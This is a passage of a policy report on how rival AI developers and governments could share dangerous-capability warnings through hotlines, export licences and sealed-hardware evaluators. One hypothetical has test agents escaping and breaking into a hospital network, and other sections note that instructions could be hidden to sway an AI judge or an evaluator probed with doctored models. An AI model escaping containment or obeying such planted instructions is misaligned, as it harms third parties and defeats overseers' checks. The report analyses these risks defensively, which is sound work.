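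Berkowitz noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that could set off a nuclear weapon. A channel also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

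Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement. None of these promises settles what a warning should contain or what the recipient may do with it.

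### Which parts of a finding could pass through it

The channel seems best suited to an incident that has already crossed the border. Suppose A's agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese hospital's network. American officials could tell China that the attack was an accident and send the network addresses the agents are using, so the hospital can block them. China would have good reason to listen because it could check the addresses within minutes. The information would be nearly useless a week later, so a leak or misuse would do A little harm. Most importantly, the message might keep China from mistaking an accident for an American attack.

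A warning about an unreleased model is harder to send. American officials could reveal that the capability exists, but China might suspect them of boasting, or of trying to frighten Chinese developers into slowing down. Saying how strong the capability is would make the warning more credible, but it would also reveal A's lead. That can make a close race more dangerous, as in the model by Emery and colleagues. An exact score would also be less useful to China than advice on which systems to protect.

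A's elicitation method should almost never go through the channel, because China's intelligence agencies could use it just as the NSA could. One plausible exception is for models that Chinese developers have released for anyone to download. If American testers found prompts that made such a model help with a biological weapon, they could send China the prompts without revealing anything about an American model. The developer could then test its next model with them, although it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded. Information about how A's training produced a capability is the layer least likely to be shared, since it would help a rival country more than any other layer would, while doing the least to protect a hospital.

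If states used inspectors instead of a hotline, some of the OPCW's methods would carry over. A Chinese inspector could question an American model under supervision, without seeing its training data, and take home only a short report. But chemical inspectors have a list of substances to look for, and a test can settle whether a sample contains mustard gas. Like any other outside tester, an AI inspector who wasn't allowed to see A's elicitation method could easily miss what a model can do. Each side would also have to trust the other's equipment. After UNSCOM, Chinese officials would be foolish to accept American testing computers in their data centres without taking them apart first, and American officials would surely feel the same about Chinese ones.

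### Export controls on both sides

Even a useful warning may need a licence. US export rules restrict giving China certain technical knowledge, including how to develop software that breaks into computers. There are exceptions for reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it and for responding to a cyber incident. A could probably use these to warn a Chinese company about a flaw in its router, but they are much less likely to cover A's method for finding thousands of flaws. The June directive against Anthropic's models also showed that the government can add new restrictions within hours. A would do better to give its warning to American officials, who can authorise their own disclosures.

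China restricts warnings in the other direction. Since 2021 it has barred people from giving details of an undisclosed security flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Companies must report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't told it promptly. That penalty could make Chinese researchers wary of sharing a dangerous finding about an AI model abroad before telling the government.

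In October 2026 China proposed further controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. A Chinese developer could therefore publish a warning more easily than it could send the details to an American rival in confidence.

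The two governments could each issue a standing licence for an agreed set of incident details, such as network addresses, the time an incident began and the kind of system at risk. Officials could then send a warning at night without first consulting an export lawyer. The governments would have to decide what counts as an incident before writing the licences.

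## Sealed hardware that judges a secret without handing it over

Developer A couldn't realistically sue Beijing for misusing a warning, and it would struggle to prove that a rival had copied a prompting technique. In both cases, A has to trust people who have already read its file not to exploit it. In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose what they call an "ironclad NDA". A sealed computer would read the file first, and people on the other side would see it only after the two sides had agreed on terms.

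They turn Arrow's paradox into a game between a seller with an invention and a buyer who might pay for it.

### Why the seller discloses nothing

Suppose the invention is worth *v* if the buyer invests in it. On its own, the seller could earn only a share *a* of that value, so its outside option is *av*. The seller can disclose a part worth *d*, and the buyer then either pays a price *P* or uses that part for free.

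| | Seller receives | Buyer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | *P* + *a*(*v* − *d*) | *d* − *P* |
| Buyer takes the idea | *a*(*v* − *d*) | *d* |

Once the buyer has seen the idea, it does better by taking it than by paying any price above zero. The seller expects this, and whatever it discloses reduces what it could earn alone, so it discloses nothing. If *v* is $5 million and *a* is 20%, the seller earns $1 million, the buyer gets nothing, and the other $4 million of value is never created.

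This result assumes that the law gives no protection and that the seller cares only about money. Neither assumption fully holds for a warning. If A wants B's model to be safer more than it fears B will misuse the warning, A will share it even without a contract.

### Getting paid with a threat or a sample

The economists James Anton and Dennis Yao found two ways for a seller to earn something from an idea without legal protection. In the first, a 1994 model, the seller reveals the whole idea to one of two competing companies, then threatens to tell the other. Anton and Yao (2005) call this the blackmail model in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*.

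Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company using the idea alone would earn $100 million, and that two companies using it would earn $30 million each. If the first company kept the idea and paid nothing, the seller could go to the second, which would pay up to about $30 million, and the first would lose $70 million. So the first company offers the seller roughly $30 million to stay quiet. The threat to sell to the second company is believable because the seller would profit from doing it. The payment depends on what the idea earns in the market, which keeps out sellers with worthless ideas.

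This is perverse when the secret is dangerous. A would show B how to make a model break into networks, then ask for money not to tell developer C. If B refused, A would have to give another company a method of attack. If B paid, C might never hear about a danger that its own models could also pose. The threat is also hard to believe from a developer that shares findings because it fears the harm they could do.

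The second way is to give away a sample. In the model of Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, knowledge raises a company's chance of developing a product worth *M* to whichever company succeeds alone. Each of two buyers starts with a chance *α*, and the seller's full knowledge would raise it to *θ*. The seller openly discloses enough to raise both buyers' chances to *r*, and they bid for the rest. It also puts an amount *L* of its own money at risk, which it loses if the winning bidder doesn't become the only company to succeed. In equilibrium,

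*r* = *L*/*M* + (1 − *L*/(*αM*))*θ*

If *M* is $100 million, *α* is 20% and *θ* is 60%, a seller that risks $5 million has to give away enough to raise both buyers to 50%, and earns $10 million on average. If it risks $10 million, it can stop at 40% and earn $20 million. A seller with nothing to risk gives everything away and earns nothing. The deposit and the sample together persuade buyers because a seller with less knowledge would be more likely to lose its deposit.

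A sample of an attack method might be enough to cause harm. Telling the buyers privately wouldn't entirely solve this, because the seller's payment then depends on a threat to disclose the idea publicly. The deposit looks more useful, because it would make a false alarm expensive without revealing more about the method. A could place $50 million with a third party and forfeit it if an independent test contradicted its warning. But A and B would need to agree on the test, and a rich company might risk $50 million to slow down a competitor.

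In a related model, *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) finds that when legal protection is limited, inventors protect large inventions mainly by keeping them secret. If AI developers do the same, they will be least willing to share their most important findings.

### A negotiation inside a sealed computer

Companies routinely encrypt data they store or send. But an AI model normally has to work on a readable copy of a customer's question (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that protects this copy by running the program in isolation, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read what the program is working on.

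The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed certificate containing a short fingerprint that identifies the exact program it is running. A and B can both read the code beforehand, compute its fingerprint and refuse to send anything if it doesn't match the one in the certificate.

Stephenson and colleagues' negotiation has four steps:

1. The seller gives its secret to an AI agent inside the TEE, and the buyer gives its own agent a spending limit.
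2. The seller's agent shows the buyer's agent everything.
3. The two agents bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the program sends the secret to the buyer and the money to the seller. If either refuses or time runs out, it deletes the whole session.

If talks fail, the only party on the buyer's side that has seen the secret is an agent that no longer exists. This could also reassure B's lawyers, who worry that reading a rival's secrets will expose the company to a lawsuit. *Attracting skeptical buyers* (Anton and Yao, 2008) describes sellers who give up confidentiality altogether to attract buyers with that worry. With a TEE, B could show that none of its staff had seen A's prompts.

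In the model, each side gets what it would have earned without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. The price is therefore

*P* = *v*(1 + *a*)/2

The seller of the $5 million invention could earn $1 million alone. The deal adds $4 million, which the seller and buyer split equally at a price of $3 million. The paper's main theorem is that full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium, provided that both agents faithfully serve their owners and the hardware is secure enough for a secret of that value. Both sides then do better than they would without the TEE, as long as the seller couldn't earn the full value alone.

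That last condition matters for AI because a leading developer can use its own elicitation method and might earn 90% of the method's value without B. The price would then be 95% of the value, and each side would gain only 5%. The design helps an inventor with no factory much more than it helps a company like A.

Sealed hardware also protects the secret only until the deal. Once the program releases A's method, B's engineers can read it, remember it and use it in products. That may not matter to an inventor who has sold the idea at full price, but it would matter to A, which would still need a permitted-use clause and some way of detecting whether B had broken it.

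Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the evidence for it, could remove the need to trust hardware. Stephenson and colleagues prefer to show the agent everything, because a buyer who can only ask for proofs must know what to ask. For example, a buyer who learns only that an object can lift 10,000 pounds may expect a forklift and receive an elephant.

### What happens when an agent makes a mistake

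The buyer's agent might misjudge the invention and offer the wrong amount. To limit the damage, the buyer caps the agent's budget, and the seller's agent rejects any offer below the right price.

Suppose inventions can be worth up to $10 million, and the seller could always earn 20% of an invention's value without the buyer. The buyer sets the cap at $6 million, the right price for a $10 million invention. The next table shows what happens to the $5 million invention.

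| The agent tries to offer | Result | Seller receives | Buyer gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million (correct) | Deal | $3 million | +$2 million |
| $2.5 million | The seller's agent refuses | $1 million, working alone | $0 |
| $4 million | Deal | $4 million | +$1 million |
| $8 million | The cap cuts the offer to $6 million | $6 million | −$1 million |

Without the cap, the last mistake would have cost the buyer $3 million. Stephenson and colleagues consider errors in either direction, with every size up to some maximum equally likely. With these numbers, the buyer stops gaining on average when the maximum error reaches $4 million without a cap, or $6 million with one.

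They describe the mechanism as surprisingly robust, but the cap helps less when the seller has a good alternative. If the seller could earn half the value alone, the formulas give a limit of $2.5 million without a cap and only about $2.9 million with one. A probably resembles this seller.

The rule against low offers also blocks some worthwhile deals, such as the refused $2.5 million offer, which would have left both sides better off than no deal. If errors are as often too low as too high, half of all worthwhile deals fail. When a deal fails, an investor loses some profit, but a developer might miss a warning and release a dangerous model.

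### Do AI agents recognise a secure environment?

The seller's agent should reveal everything inside a genuine TEE and very little anywhere else. But a language model can't inspect the machine it runs on, so it has to judge whether the TEE is genuine from the text it receives. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten models handle such evidence.

Each model played a seller's agent answering a buyer's question about an invention. Bottazzi and Park used ten inventions and four versions of the evidence, and ran each combination five times, for 2,000 runs in all. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored every answer from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything).

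| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It is in a TEE, with no proof | 0.445 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| It is in a TEE, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim that a conversation was private raised disclosure by nearly half, while a passing certificate added very little. In a security system, the certificate should have the larger effect, because anyone can claim that a conversation is private.

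The effect of a passed attestation varied widely between models. Seven disclosed more and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-5.2's barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.57 to 0.16, and GPT-4o also disclosed much less. A failed attestation made all ten models disclose less than they did with the bare claim, with reductions ranging from 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% for Grok 4.

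None of this took place in a real TEE, and the certificates were fake. Bottazzi and Park point out that a real TEE would have hidden the answers they needed to score. An agent might also hold back for reasons unrelated to security. Bottazzi and Park first suspected that the models didn't understand the protection after their earlier experiment with the board game Diplomacy, in which AI players formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate in secret.

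A can instead have ordinary software, rather than a language model, check the certificate and refuse to load the secret if the check fails. The agent would then need only a firm instruction to disclose. This should protect against false claims of privacy, although the experiment gives some reason to test whether the agent follows the instruction.

### Promising to forget

Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have seen. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) use an imaginary pill called X to ask what changes if a player can commit to forgetting. In their version of Arrow's paradox, an American agent offers the KGB a list of spies. The KGB pays, holds him while it checks the list, and can get its money back if it takes the pill and forgets the names.

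People can't forget a secret on demand, which is why companies argue over residuals clauses. An AI agent in a TEE comes close to doing so, because the program can delete everything the agent saw. Schlegel and Sun also suggest using information once and then destroying it. For example, two generals could inspect each other's weapons, settle a dispute based on what they saw, and leave without knowledge that would help them attack.

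For a warning, letting information be used once works better than selling it. A doesn't need to show B's engineers its prompts if a program can use the prompts for one safety test and then delete them.

### What a sealed evaluator could tell a rival

If the secret is a warning, the program shouldn't delete everything when talks fail. The two agents might disagree about the price of A's method, and B would then release its model without having heard of the danger. A should have the program report that the danger exists whatever happens, and make only the method depend on a deal. The program could release any of the following.

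| What the program releases | What B learns | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that A's claim is true | The capability exists | B's own model may be different |
| A's score and the test conditions | How strong the capability is | B also learns how far ahead A is |
| The score of B's model under A's method | Whether B's own model is dangerous | B doesn't learn what to repair |
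| The method itself | How to repeat the test | B can use it in products |

How much a bare confirmation persuades B depends on how often the evaluator is wrong. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A's claim is true, and the evaluator confirms 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. After a confirmation, B should raise that estimate to 69%. If the evaluator instead confirms 30% of false claims, B should raise it to only 43%. The companies could estimate these error rates beforehand by testing the evaluator on models whose abilities they both already know.

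The third option seems much better. A puts its elicitation method into the TEE, B puts in its own unreleased model, and only B receives the result. B no longer has to wonder whether A is exaggerating, because the test runs on B's model. B learns less about A's lead because A doesn't reveal its own score, and A learns nothing about how good B's model is.

B could still try to extract the method by submitting doctored models. It might build one that fails whenever A's prompts contain a certain phrase, then learn from the score whether they do. Ten yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, far too few to reconstruct several pages of prompts, but thousands of detailed scores might be enough. A should therefore allow only a few tests and have the program release as little as possible about each.

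Repairs are harder when B receives only a result, because B would know that its model can take over a network but not which prompts to block. B could delay the release, restrict who may use the model, or search for the weakness itself. A could later offer the method under an ordinary NDA, which B would have more reason to sign after seeing its own result.

The program also can't investigate beyond its instructions. METR's researchers noticed gaps in the records OpenAI had given them about the Hugging Face break-in and went back for more, whereas a sealed program would have processed only the first batch.

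### The first tests with real secrets

Google DeepMind came close to this arrangement in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a small Gemini model in which the evaluators couldn't see the model's internal numbers, called weights, and Google couldn't see the evaluators' questions. Google mainly wanted to prevent benchmark contamination, which happens when a model has already seen the test questions and scores better than it should.

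*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from the non-profit OpenMined, gives more detail. OpenMined's PySyft software managed how each side submitted, approved and ran confidential code and data. The auditing group AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that creates AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own prompts. Google couldn't see the model's answers either.

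OpenMined had tried something similar in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, they used Nvidia's H100 chips to run GPT-2, an open-source model, in place of Anthropic's own. The biology questions were public too, so neither side risked exposing a secret, whereas both sides used real secrets in the 2026 pilot.

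If B took Google's place and A took the evaluators', the same design would let A test B's model with its own prompts. But a hacking test also needs a whole simulated network, like "The Last Ones", which would have to run inside the sealed environment or connect to it safely. If A's elicitation method included extra training, the TEE would need enough computing power to train B's model as well. The pilot doesn't show whether any of this is practical for a company's largest model.

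The evaluators also had to send their secrets to Google's cloud. Attestation is supposed to make that acceptable, but a rival would probably prefer a machine in a data centre that neither company owns.

Similar methods might even help with A's training data, which A is least willing to share. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how outsiders used PySyft to investigate a private training data set held by the research group EleutherAI without seeing the sensitive contents. A could give a program a description of the data it thinks produced its model's hacking ability, and the program could check B's planned training data for anything similar and report the result to B.

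CAISI has begun to study these methods. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a cooperative research agreement on March 27. CAISI and OpenMined plan to use PySyft for evaluations in which the model, data or test must stay confidential, including for reasons of national security. CAISI wants the research to inform voluntary standards and best practices. The announcement gives effects on the workforce and productivity as examples of what to measure, and doesn't mention dangerous capabilities.

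CAISI had apparently published no results from the agreement by early December. It also wasn't a named partner in Google's pilot, even though the pilot used the same software. CAISI would be a natural host for a test between two rival developers, since it already has agreements with several. But a developer worried about what intelligence agencies might do with its method would want to know who could physically reach the machine.

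### Who checks the evaluator

An attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to read the code to judge whether the program is any good. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how an auditor can compare the hardware's certificate with fingerprints of publicly available source code, and use public logs to check later what ran on a given day. Kerner reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere plans to publish the software behind its own sealed service so that auditors can confirm it doesn't record or leak customers' data. A and B could publish their evaluator's code in the same way and keep only the prompts and models secret.

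This works best if the evaluator follows a simple rule, such as counting how many of ten attacks succeeded. If a language model acts as the judge, an auditor can confirm that it is the one both companies chose, but can't tell from its weights whether it will judge fairly. A could also hide instructions in its file to influence the judge. Where a test can measure success directly, the companies shouldn't use an AI judge.

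The hardware also has weaknesses. Schlegel and Sun note that researchers have extracted secrets from TEEs by measuring cache timing and by exploiting speculative execution, the processor's guessing ahead that made Meltdown and Spectre possible. Someone with physical access to a machine has further ways to attack it. In November 2026, the AI service OpenRouter disconnected three providers after a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. According to Miller, one of the three was apparently Phala, which offers only TEE-based services. That doesn't establish that the hardware failed, because the software around a TEE can leak too.

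Defenders of TEEs reply that the hardware only has to be better than the alternative, which is often a promise that nobody can check. Stephenson and colleagues also suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that breaking into one reveals nothing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that researchers at a May 2026 workshop discussed other ways to check AI systems without full access, including zero-knowledge proofs and repeating the computation.

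Splitting the secret leaves the risk that providers will conspire to steal it. If *k* of them must work together, *q* is the chance that someone catches them and *C* is what each would then lose, theft doesn't pay as long as

*v* ≤ *C* × *kq*/(1 − *q*)

Stephenson and colleagues imagine five providers, any three of which could reconstruct the secret. They set *C* at $7.5 billion, assuming that a provider caught stealing would lose its whole TEE business, and *q* at only 4.4%. With these values, the arrangement could protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion.

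They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result is sensitive to them. One is that conspiracies attract extra attention. If three conspirators were no easier to catch than three separate thieves, the limit would fall to about $340 million, barely more than the $300 million that B gained by copying A's method into a training run in the earlier example on deterrence.

The calculation also applies only to thieves who want money and fear losing customers. An intelligence agency might order the providers to cooperate, or secretly break into their machines. A method for making a biological weapon could do far more damage than its price reflects. A could reasonably risk a valuable set of bug-finding prompts in a TEE, but it should keep a weapon recipe out of any machine that a hostile government might be able to reach.
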